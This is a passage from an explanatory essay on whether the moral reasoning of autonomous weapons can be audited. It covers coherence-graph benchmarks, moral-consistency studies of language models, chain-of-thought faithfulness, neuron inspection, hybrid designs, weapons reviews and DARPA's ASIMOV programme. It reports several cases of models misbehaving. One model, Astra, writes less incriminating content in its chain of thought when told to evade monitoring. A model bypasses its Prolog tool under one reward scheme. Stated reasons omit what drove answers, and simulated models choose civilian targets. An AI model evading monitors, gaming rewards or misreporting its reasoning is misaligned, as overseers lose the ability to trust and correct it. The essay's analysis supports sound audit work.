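Sentences a and b conflict, because the living room cannot be both hot and cold. Sentences a and e are consistent, because the room can be both hot and bright. Sentences a and c have no link, because they concern different rooms. The test used more abstract statements, such as "q₁ is P". A model received all the propositions in one prompt and had to return the graph.

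The 76 graphs had between 5 and 23 propositions each. Half were sparse, typically with links between about 20 percent of the pairs of propositions, and half were dense, with about 73 percent. The Vincennes graph, at 17 percent, is similar to the larger sparse ones.

Huntsman and Thomas scored the answers with a measure called micro F1. An F1 score combines precision p, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, with recall r, the share of the correct answers that the model found:

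`F1 = 2pr / (p + r)`

If a model outputs 40 links, 30 of them are right, and the true graph has 50, then p is 0.75, r is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. The micro version adds up the results for all the labels, here consistent (+1), inconsistent (−1) and unlinked (0), before it applies the formula.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.90 on sparse graphs and 0.69 on dense ones. QwQ-32B, which anyone can download, scored 0.92 and 0.62. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as o1-mini on sparse graphs. The weakest model, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored around 0.4 on both kinds. Scores varied a lot between graphs, with a reported spread for o1-mini of ±0.17 on sparse graphs and ±0.18 on dense ones.

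If the 0.90 score counts all three labels, as its description suggests, it is the share of pairs that the model labelled correctly. A program that reported no links would then average about 0.80 on the sparse graphs, because about 80 percent of their pairs are unlinked. Huntsman and Thomas do not give this comparison. On the same reading, a score of 0.90 on a graph the size of the Vincennes one would mean about 21 wrong labels among 210 pairs, and the Vincennes graph has only 36 links.

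A high score does not guarantee the right decision either. The original convoy graph has four propositions and therefore six pairs. Suppose a model gets five of them right but reverses the link between the hospital and the strike, from −0.8 to +0.8. With the convoy and the hospital as compulsory facts, striking still scores 0.4, but holding fire drops from 1.3 to −0.3. The drone attacks because the hospital now counts in favour of the strike. Huntsman maintains that the method tolerates errors that barely change the score of any division, but reversing an important link changes some of those scores substantially.

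Some models also omitted propositions or, occasionally, invented new ones. Huntsman and Thomas repaired the omissions before scoring and excluded the answers with invented propositions, at most 10 out of 608 for any model. They point out that software can easily detect invented propositions. It can also easily detect omissions if someone has a complete list of the propositions that should be included.

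A further test expressed uncertainty through statements such as "q₁ is 0.619 P", and the scores hardly changed. But under the prompt's instructions, anything from 0.5 upward counted as P and anything lower as not P, so the models only had to compare each number with 0.5. That is much easier than judging a doubtful radar report.

All these models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. Language models have improved greatly since then, so newer ones may do much better, particularly on dense graphs. Huntsman and the cybersecurity paper both say that OpenAI's later reasoning models build graphs accurately, but they reprint the original results and give no benchmark scores for the later models.

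The closest recent work, *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026), aims instead to measure how stable a model's reasoning is. One model answers the same question many times, a second model breaks each answer into linked facts, and software measures how much the resulting graphs differ. The second model is meant to reduce the bias that might arise if a model assessed itself. As the gratitude example shows, a model's reasoning can be stable and still wrong.

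### Using the method on a warship

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds new technology for the US military, helped pay for the benchmark study, although Huntsman and Thomas note that their views are not official policy. Nobody in these studies used the method to make a military decision in real time, and *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* calls for experiments by users in practical settings.

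The benchmark contains no moral propositions, which is a serious gap because the rating prompt asks about logic. "There is a hospital nearby" and "the drone should strike now" are not contradictory, so a model that follows the prompt closely could rate them as fully consistent. They conflict only if the graph also contains a principle, such as "one ought not to endanger hospitals", and some facts about the bomb. Huntsman's graph of the Melian Dialogue includes claims about justice, but there is no agreed correct graph to compare it with.

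The benchmark also supplies finished sentences, but a weapon would have to work from sensor data. Automation might have helped the Vincennes with altitude, because software that read it directly from the ship's data would probably have entered "climbing", contradicting the false report of a descent. But the software would have received the same misleading transponder code as the operator, and could have caught the mistake only by comparing the distance setting with the aircraft's position. The ship's Aegis combat system could not identify the type of aircraft, and Crowe stressed that this was still a matter for human judgment.

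The captain also had little time. Huntsman and Thomas acknowledge that reasoning models are slow and expensive to run. A ship could run 25 copies at once, but each new report might relate to any proposition already in the graph, so the software would have to rate those pairs every time a report arrived. Ratings that took 40 seconds would have come too late, because Rogers gave the order within 30 seconds of the first report that the aircraft was descending.

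The benchmark also does not include anyone who is trying to deceive the model. Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships in April 1988 sent no transponder code, but in its review, the U.S. Department of Defense warned that an attacker might disguise itself by using a civilian code or flying along an air corridor. Giving these signs more weight in the graph helps such an attacker, but giving them less puts airliners in more danger. A model that rates consistency cannot determine the right weight, because a civilian code is consistent with both an airliner and a fighter in disguise. The choice depends on how often each occurs and how much risk to passengers a navy will accept to protect its crews.

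## Can the moral reasoning of trained models be audited instead?

A navy could train a program on thousands of past encounters at sea, along with what experienced officers thought each ship should have done, instead of deciding how much a civilian transponder code should count. Nobody would write a rule or draw a link, and the program's moral judgment would depend on millions or billions of internal weights.

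### Learning from people's answers

Training starts with a program that answers badly. The training software gives the program a situation, such as a driver who speeds through a checkpoint with a bleeding child in the back seat, and compares its answer with a person's. It then adjusts the program's weights slightly to make the person's answer more likely. After enough examples, the program can often give sensible answers about new situations, such as a driver who speeds through because his brakes have failed.

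Delphi was an early example of a model trained to make moral judgments. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report in *Incoherent by Design?* that its developers trained it on 1.7 million ethical judgments from crowd workers. A model trained this way learns what the crowd workers think, and probably few of those workers have ever had to decide whether to bomb a convoy.

Current language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which includes much moral argument. Further training rewards the answers that people prefer. If someone asks such a model whether a drone should attack, it writes a verdict and reasons, one word or part of a word at a time. When the verdict comes first, the reasons written after it cannot have produced it. Many newer models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer.

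Trained models can handle cases that written rules miss. A rule might list a white flag and raised hands as signs of surrender. A soldier who waves a bandage from a cellar window shows neither, but a model trained on many descriptions of surrender may still recognise the surrender. Similarly, anyone who knows that fighters used the bakery last week can understand the order "Leave the bakery alone unless they move back in", but a rule-based controller needs somebody to translate it first.

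A defender of trained models can also point out that armies assess recruits without inspecting their brains, by watching how they behave and asking them to explain themselves. Auditors can do both with a model, and they can also examine its internals.

### Testing behaviour over many cases

Behavioural tests can be cheap. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five models using 3,000 calls and estimates that anyone can repeat the whole experiment in about an hour for around $30. If a model made no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, a tester could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below about 1 in 1,000, but only if the test cases resembled the ones the model will meet.

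Nokhiz and her colleagues tested whether models apply a single ethical stance consistently. They wrote four scenarios, such as whether to lie to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario, they wrote three questions in the spirit of deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, three in the spirit of utilitarianism, and three in the spirit of virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting. The questions did not name the stance. Three fairly small models each answered all 36 questions, giving 108 answers.

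AI agents and human annotators then translated each answer into logical formulas, and the researchers compared the three answers that each model gave for the same scenario and stance. These are the totals from their results for each scenario:

| Stance | Pairs of answers that conflicted |
|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 |

The study's headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78 percent, comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of the 9 pairs were contradictory. Across all scenarios and stances, the rate was about 18 percent. The paper reports averages of 22 percent for utilitarianism and about 14 percent for virtue ethics, but its results for the separate scenarios average 19 and 8 percent.

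Some of the conflicts may also come from the method. In a scenario about library funding, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B called spending on small branches "morally justifiable" and correct. The translation turned this into an obligation, which conflicted with another answer that favouring busy branches might be justifiable. Two policies can both be justifiable, so the model may not have contradicted itself. The questions also differed in substance, since one asked about lying to the mother and another about telling her the truth. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that the translation can lose nuance and that the wording may have introduced unintended cues.

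*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger test, using 2,939 dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each dilemma in its original form and in 11 edited versions. Small irrelevant edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent.

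How the researchers asked the question affected the verdicts even more. When they changed the order of verdict and explanation, or moved the instructions, the verdicts agreed only about two-thirds of the time. Only 35.7 percent matched across all three ways of asking, one of which gave the model no instructions. Sorting the free-form answers into categories may account for part of that drop, since two people who sorted a sample weighted toward ambiguous answers agreed on only 66 percent of them. Even so, a weapon that judged an attack differently depending on whether the pilot's report began "I saw" or "the pilot saw" would be very hard to certify by testing.

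Larger models may do better. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group or another. Takemoto measured how much nine factors, such as people's ages and the number of lives at stake, influenced each model's choices, and compared the results with those from 40 million human decisions. The distance D from the human results fell with model size S roughly as

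`D ∝ S^(−0.10)`

Because 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79, a model ten times larger is about 21 percent closer to the human results. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the advantage was greatest among small models. However, size accounts for only about half of the variation between models, and the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates.

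Closeness to human answers is a doubtful standard for a weapon. The nine factors include social status and physical fitness, so a model that matched people would also copy whatever weight they gave to those two. The law of armed conflict does not protect civilians less for being poor or unfit. Takemoto also notes that most of the human answers came from Western countries.

All three studies judged one dilemma at a time. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by contrast, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in 90 simulated crises that lasted several turns. All three models chose some civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. On the study's own scale, the civilian harm that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, which a test with separate dilemmas would have missed.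 The study used unmodified public models that are now old, so its rates are weak evidence about current models or models adapted for military use.

### Reading the stated reasons

Some trained systems give no reasons for their outputs. The Responsible Statecraft opinion piece *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* objects that targeting software based on deep learning produces probability scores and threat classifications, so the officer who approves a target cannot inspect the premises behind them. A language model can at least write down premises, but they may not be the ones that led to its answer.

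Suppose a model that controls a drone receives a photograph of two trucks in a file named "approved_target_07". The model recommends an attack and explains that the trucks are carrying ammunition. An auditor changes the file name to "image_07", and the model recommends holding fire. The explanation may have been true, but it didn't mention that the recommendation depended on the file name.

Researchers have found similar gaps in real models. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 study in which models gave fluent justifications that omitted what had driven their answers, and a 2025 study that found the same problem in models that reason at length. They also compared the models' stated reasons with their choices in more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic moral dilemmas. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development,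 which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

About 86 percent of the models' answers fell in the two highest stages, compared with about 20 percent for people, and the tone barely changed from one dilemma to the next. Reasons and choices broadly matched, but some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. This finding is open to dispute because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at different stages can make the same choice for different reasons. Other language models also scored the answers. The uniform tone should still concern auditors, because if a model appeals to human dignity in every case, the appeal cannot explain why it attacked one convoy and spared another.

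A more direct test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. If adding a serious mistake to a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not rely on that step. The results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on medical questions would not carry over to targeting.

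*MoReBench* (2025) offers evidence in favour of trusting the stated reasoning. It found that replacing three models' chains of thought with other text, including arguments against the models' own views, could change which action the models chose. It concluded that the reasoning was "moderately faithful" in moral cases. The experiment shows that what a model writes can influence what it does, but not that the model writes down everything that influences it. In the example of the trucks, new text about a nearby school might well have stopped the attack, even though the file name had also influenced the decision.

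An auditor may not even be able to read a model's full reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* obtained the full reasoning from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but only summaries from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A summary can omit the sentence an investigator needs. An armed force could make access to the full text a condition of buying a model.

The chain of thought may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less *monitorable* than its predecessor, meaning that an observer reading its chain of thought is less able to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI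 also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Still, it concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Astra's use of looped Transformers raised a further concern. These pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. That is a prediction about future models, but weapons stay in service for decades, and a review method that depends on readable reasoning might not work for the software that later replaces the original.

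### Inspecting the model's internal activity

Auditors with access to a model's weights can record the activity of its units, or neurons. Each neuron responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined one of the models from the consistency test as it answered 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a platform that lists the most active neurons and gives an AI-written description of what each one responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description matched a fixed set of terms.

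About 5 percent of the listed neurons were ethics-related, whatever the type of prompt. The first of these typically came third in the list for the 31 prompts about a runaway trolley and ninth for the other dilemmas and role-plays. Many of the most active neurons had descriptions related to the setting, such as levers or the military, rather than to ethics. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley answers, recommended against it in one, and gave no clear recommendation in 11.

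Ethics may have made up more than 5 percent of the reasoning, because a neuron that responds to injuries may be morally important in how the model weighs a dilemma about wounded people, even if the neuron's description never mentions ethics. A high rank also does not prove that a neuron influenced the recommendation. Dasdan and his co-authors measured how common ethics-related activity is, how highly it ranks, and what the model recommends. They separate these from a fourth thing an audit could measure, whether the activity causes the recommendation, which they did not measure.

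Researchers have to interfere with the model to measure the fourth, for instance by switching off a neuron and checking whether the verdict changes. Dasdan and colleagues cite a study in which Yu and others located patterns of activity linked to moral concerns in several families of models and changed the models' outputs by strengthening or weakening those patterns. Changing a pattern inside a model is the equivalent of deleting a proposition from a coherence graph, except that researchers must first find the pattern and establish what it represents.

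The audit has serious, openly stated limits. It covers one small model and one answer per prompt. Nobody checked the AI-written neuron descriptions against these prompts, and there were no comparable prompts without moral content, so 5 percent might be normal for any subject. The scores also combine activity from reading the prompt with activity from writing the answer, so a neuron described as "harm to civilians" could be active because of the dilemma or because the model's reply mentioned civilians. Two prompts that differed only in spacing shared only six of their ten most active neurons. An investigator who reran a weapon's decision would need to know how much of such a difference was chance.

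### Letting an explicit component decide

Many designs combine the two approaches. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which a neural network handles the variety of ordinary language and a symbolic program does the reasoning that people need to verify. Systems that use language models to build coherence graphs divide the work the same way. In another version, a model translates a text into a logic program and a solver runs it. *DeonticBench* (2026) cites research in which this improved faithfulness, because the solver's steps actually produce the answer.

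However, the written rules have to control the decision. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten numbered rules of engagement for a military checkpoint, each with a priority. ROE-01 forbids lethal or violent force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", and ROE-10 calls for defensive monitoring if the intent is ambiguous. An officer could read all ten in a minute, but a language model applies them and a second language model checks its decisions. A log entry such as "ROE-01 satisfied" would record the second model's assessment of the first model's decision.

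Suppose engineers replace the second model with an ordinary rule-checking program. A car approaches the checkpoint without slowing down, and the program requires an input for whether hostile intent is confirmed. If a trained model supplies the answer "yes", the rest of the log will be logical, but the most important judgment will have come from the trained model.

The engineers could limit the model to facts that people can check on video, such as "car", "60 km/h" and "passed the stop sign", and define hostile intent in the rules. An auditor could then trace the whole decision from those facts. But the definition would probably also count the father with the bleeding child as hostile, and cases like his are what made a trained model attractive. If the engineers leave more of the judgment to the model, an auditor can explain less of the decision from the log.

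Even a model that only reads reports can cause the logic that follows to reach a wrong conclusion. It might turn "no civilians remain except in the clinic" into "no civilians remain". *CPUNeSy* (2026), which tests a hybrid on legal and medical problems, warns that a model can misread a contract or clinical note even when the later inference passes verification. The proof about the drone and the "empty" house had the same limit. *CPUNeSy* recommends showing users the source evidence and marking which answers the system has checked.

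A trained model can also bypass the logic. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) taught language models to solve school arithmetic problems with Prolog, a logic programming language. It found a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, and under one reward scheme a model could avoid reasoning through Prolog. A weapon's model could do something similar by entering "attack permitted" as a fact when the rules were supposed to derive it. Engineers can prevent this shortcut by letting the model enter only facts from a fixed list that excludes conclusions.

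*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stronger barrier. Legal officers would review the rules of engagement, written as clauses that software can execute. For certain kinds of engagement, the system could use force only if the separate legal checks of several designated officers all allowed it, so one compromised component could not authorise an attack. This is useful protection against tampering, but it would not help if all the checks received the same false report that a hospital was empty. The proposal also leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

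### How trained models and hybrids do on the five tests

The table compares a language model that decides by itself with a hybrid in which the model supplies facts and a rule-based program decides:

| Test | Language model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The stated reasons are; the weights are not | The facts, rules and steps are; the perception is not |
| Faithful | The stated reasons may omit what drove the answer | Yes, from the facts to the decision |
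| Repeatable | Yes, if the log keeps the exact model, input, settings and random numbers | Yes, on the same condition |
| Contestable | An auditor can change the input and see the new verdict, but may not learn why it changed | An auditor can change a fact or rule and trace the effect |
| Grounded | The log can keep the image, but the moral judgment has no identifiable source | Each fact can lead to an image, and each rule to its author |

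For an audit to be repeatable, an armed force would have to keep a copy of every version of the model it used. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it at any time, and an investigator might then question a different model from the one that recommended the strike.

Grounding is the greater weakness of a model that decides alone. If a rule-based weapon accepts three civilian deaths in an attack on a convoy, an auditor can find the table that allowed them and ask who wrote it. If a trained model makes the same judgment, it may be drawing on millions of human answers and a vast amount of text, and nobody can identify which part was responsible.

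For hybrids, *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) recommends records that mark which parts of an explanation the system's structure guarantees and which are the model's best effort. In the city bus case, the record would mark "attack permitted" as guaranteed and "military transport" as best effort, so an investigator would know to check the classification of the bus first.

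## How do armed forces test and review ethical behaviour?

The best hybrid designs would produce a log that marks its own weak points, but such a log is useful only if somebody has to read it. Armed forces already carry out several official checks on new weapons, mostly of their effects, their engineering, or the control that people keep over them. Some checks also call for explanations of what a weapon did, but these need not include its moral reasoning.

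### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. It does not specify a method, and states need not publish their reviews. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

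An autonomous drone is harder to review than a rifle bullet. Lawyers can study the wounds a bullet causes and reach a conclusion that holds for years, but the same drone with the same bomb may be lawful over open desert and unlawful over a town, depending on how its software picks targets. The lawyers need evidence about that software, but Article 36 doesn't specify whether they should read the code, run tests or rely on the developer's description.

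Under Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026, as quoted in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, these reviews should ensure that a weapon's use "in some, or all circumstances, is lawful". Read literally, this wording would allow a weapon with only one lawful use to pass. The treaty, however, requires reviewers to look for circumstances in which the use would be unlawful, and those circumstances matter most for a weapon that selects its own targets.

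Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, tries to make the reviews more systematic by asking what a weapon must know to justify an attack. Her example is a drone that normally identifies targets with its own camera, intelligence reports and a human operator. If the drone loses communications, the camera may still identify the target correctly, but that might not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. A reviewer could cut the communications to test whether the drone withdraws.

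A review covers only the software that the reviewers saw. The Cove recommends that Australia publish a rule on when to review AI decision-support software again after its model is updated, retrained or replaced. Scholars are still debating whether such changes require a new Article 36 review. A military can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. The Cove cites an executive order that ended the AI company Anthropic's US government contract in February 2026. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

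The United States is also speeding up some reviews. A memorandum on weapons that shoot down or disable drones calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services will not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Some details may have changed, because Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* a correction to such guidance in November.

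Ten days may be enough for a radio jammer, but if a weapon had a hundred coded rules, a reviewer checking all 4,950 pairs for conflicts would have to check 495 a day. The memorandum also requires officials to document their reasons for refusing a request to use a counter-drone system. The published summary mentions no similar duty for approvals, although an investigator would probably find the reasons for an approval more useful.

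### What US and British rules require

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Defense Department issued it in 2012 and made minor changes in 2017 and 2023, according to *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph. Developers need approval from several senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must also show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt to it.

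The directive also requires systems to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Deveraux takes this to mean that operators should be able to explain how and why a machine acts, at the time and afterwards. This is close to what an auditor of moral reasoning would want, but much depends on which personnel count as relevant and what counts as an explanation. In Arkin's convoy simulation, an operator might be satisfied to learn that the mission's rules required an attack on enemy convoys, but an auditor would also want to know that the program never tried the smaller missile.

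Deveraux mainly objects that the directive describes how to develop these weapons but gives commanders little guidance on when, where and how to use them. He suggests a checklist that would require staff to set restrictions for each mission. This would help connect testing with use, because a drone that passed its tests over desert roads may later fly over a market.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the new text. The 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

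Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, summarises the memorandum's assurance section as a demand for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its accountability section concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. A weapon could meet all of these demands without recording a reason for any attack.

US targeting doctrine has a similar gap. An April 2026 revision anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine states that relying on AI alone requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Responding to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

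The US military also has five principles for AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), an invitation to bid for research contracts, gives an example of "traceable" in which developers should use transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The example doesn't mention tracing an attack back to its reasons.

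A US instruction on AI-assisted software, in force since 8 September 2026, requires development teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If a drone destroyed the wrong bus, this record might show which model had written a faulty line of code, but it would not contain the facts and rules the drone had applied to the bus.

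In Britain, Joint Service Publication 936 sets policy for military AI. In 2026, The Cove cited version 1.1, from November 2024, and its standard of "appropriate human oversight". A related policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, calls for meaningful human control and for the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. The word "appropriate" allows the same rules to cover a ship's gun that has two seconds to react and a drone that can circle for an hour, but it leaves reviewers to decide how explainable each weapon should be.

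### The UN talks

An international agreement could require traceability and explainability, but the UN expert group dropped both from its draft in September 2026. In November, the review conference in Geneva gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The two requirements could therefore return, but decisions need consensus, so any state can block them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

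After the conference, the ICRC again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban would make testing more important, because a state would need evidence that it could predict what its weapon would do. But testers can predict a weapon's behaviour without being able to explain it. They might learn that a drone always attacks vehicles of a certain shape and still not know why it treats that shape as hostile.

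### Measuring ethical difficulty and readiness

DARPA's ASIMOV programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. The programme does not build weapons or write their software. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, it will judge weapons by "military operational values", the principles, standards and qualities that guide military personnel.

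DARPA announced seven contracts in December 2024, for CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The University of New South Wales team works with Arizona State University on "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

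DARPA planned two 12-month phases, the second optional. In the first phase, each team breaks the five AI principles into testable values and builds a simulator that generates scenes as cameras, laser sensors and radar would record them. In the second, the teams simplify their benchmarks and try harder scenarios, such as an enemy who gains an advantage by pretending to have protected status. The government may also collect real sensor data to compare with the simulated scenes. Government evaluators test the results, and an ethics group and a panel of outside technical experts give advice.

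DARPA set these targets for the benchmarks themselves, not for the weapons:

| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of test cases that the benchmark can assess | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct readiness level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far a team can reduce the inputs and keep 90% of phase 1 coverage | None | Not yet set |

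For example, if a benchmark needs 100 inputs and a simplified version needs 40, the simplified version has a compactness of 2.5. A team that barely reached 80 percent coverage in phase 1 could offer a simplified version that covered 72 percent of cases.

The invitation also describes "test ports", through which evaluators can read information from inside a weapon's software as well as its final decision. This information could include the objects the weapon detected, the areas it had to avoid, its estimate of civilian harm and its alternatives. The software must be a "white box", which evaluators can inspect fully, or a "gray box", which reveals enough to check the results. DARPA acknowledges that future weapons may have to be at least gray boxes. These terms describe access to a weapon's reasoning much more clearly than "traceable" does.

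But the targets may encourage teams to ignore the test ports. In DARPA's example of repeatability, a benchmark scores 50 similar scenarios with minor variations, such as one missing test port. If 30 scenarios get the same score, repeatability is 60 percent. Losing that port would not affect a benchmark that never used it, and using fewer inputs also improves compactness. A team could therefore improve both measures by paying more attention to what the weapon does and less to why. The coverage target should limit this, because a benchmark must assess most cases, but DARPA's definition seems to count a case as covered as long as the benchmark doesn't return an error.

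DARPA also wants to measure how a weapon reasons about a scene separately from how well it recognises objects. This is sensible for research, since a poor camera could otherwise make good rules look bad. But the drone that bombed a house with a family in the cellar applied its rule correctly to a mistaken assessment of the scene. It might do well on such an ethics benchmark, so its buyers would also need to see its recognition test results.

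### From a claim about ethics to a score

The later paper that uses the convoy describes one way to produce readiness scores. Arkin and Alan Wagner did the work with Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman of Lockheed Martin, and DARPA funded it. Their method relies on an *assurance case*, a structured argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims backed by evidence. For a railway, engineers might break "the signals are safe" into claims they can test, such as "two trains never get a green light for the same track" and "a signal with a broken lamp stops the train".

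Arkin and colleagues store the testers' argument for trusting the weapon as a network, which they call an ethics knowledge graph. This network does not represent the weapon's own reasoning, though it may look like a coherence graph.

The method has five main steps:

1. The testers start with the claim that the weapon acts ethically. They cannot prove this directly, so they divide it into five claims, one for each of the US military's AI principles.
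2. They keep dividing each claim until they reach claims that they can check against observations.
3. They choose a mission and rate its *ethical difficulty*. They also rate the weapon's *ethical capability* from documents such as its design and earlier test results. Neither rating changes during the simulations.
4. A simulator generates many variants of the mission. The testers score the weapon's behaviour in them as its *ethical activity*, and information from the test ports becomes evidence for the smallest claims.
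5. The difficulty, capability and activity ratings together determine a readiness score for each principle.

For the convoy, one of the smallest claims might be "the drone never released a bomb from a position where the blast would damage the hospital". The simulator could move the hospital closer, replace the taxi with a school bus or have the convoy drive out of the authorised zone. If the drone damaged the hospital in one variant, the testers could follow the links from that run up to the larger claims that the failure undermined.

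Each score consists of a number and an optional letter. For the "responsible" principle, 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the minimum legal standard, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum.

The letters mark abilities that go beyond the law. A stands for double intention, Walzer's demand for a deliberate effort to spare civilians. B stands for honour, which might lead a weapon to abandon a lawful but dishonourable attack. D stands for help with difficult choices. For example, the law may allow soldiers to shoot a child who is attacking them, but there may be another way to stop the child. A hypothetical drone could get 2A for "responsible" and 1 for "traceable".

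The letter C stands for *jus ad bellum*, which concerns whether a war is just. But the longer explanation of the ethical concerns covers *jus post bellum*, justice after a war, including whether lawful killings might create a new generation of enemies. It mentions *jus ad bellum* only as a matter of conscience for soldiers in an unjust war. A commander who saw a C could not be sure which of these the testers had assessed.

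The definition of proportionality has a more serious problem. Arkin and colleagues describe it as avoiding excessive force in achieving a military objective, but the legal rule compares expected civilian harm with military advantage. Even the smallest bomb that could destroy the convoy might therefore be unlawful. A military lawyer would probably catch this when setting the minimum standard. If nobody did, the weapon could get a 1 for attacks that the law forbids.

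The method is unfinished. Arkin and colleagues label the graph "under development", call the scoring system "initial" and do not specify how to combine the three ratings. They use the convoy to illustrate the test procedure but report no scores for it, so there is no evidence yet that the scores would separate good weapons from bad ones.

### What the scores conceal

Suppose the drone attacks lawfully in 999 variants and bombs the hospital in the remaining one. The description of the scores does not specify how to combine these results. If a single unlawful attack meant a 0, very few weapons would ever score higher, but averaging the results could hide the hospital bombing among the 999 lawful attacks. Whatever the rule, an auditor should see the number of unlawful attacks and the worst result beside the score.

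The mission's difficulty also contributes to the final score, so a drone's readiness score might change when testers give it an easier mission, even if the drone has not changed. A commander comparing two drones would need to see the difficulty, capability and activity ratings separately.

The scores also depend on which principle testers assign each requirement to. DARPA's examples list the ability to shut down a misbehaving system under "reliable", but the US military's definitions of the principles put it under "governable". Two teams that find the same shutdown fault could therefore lower the scores for different principles.

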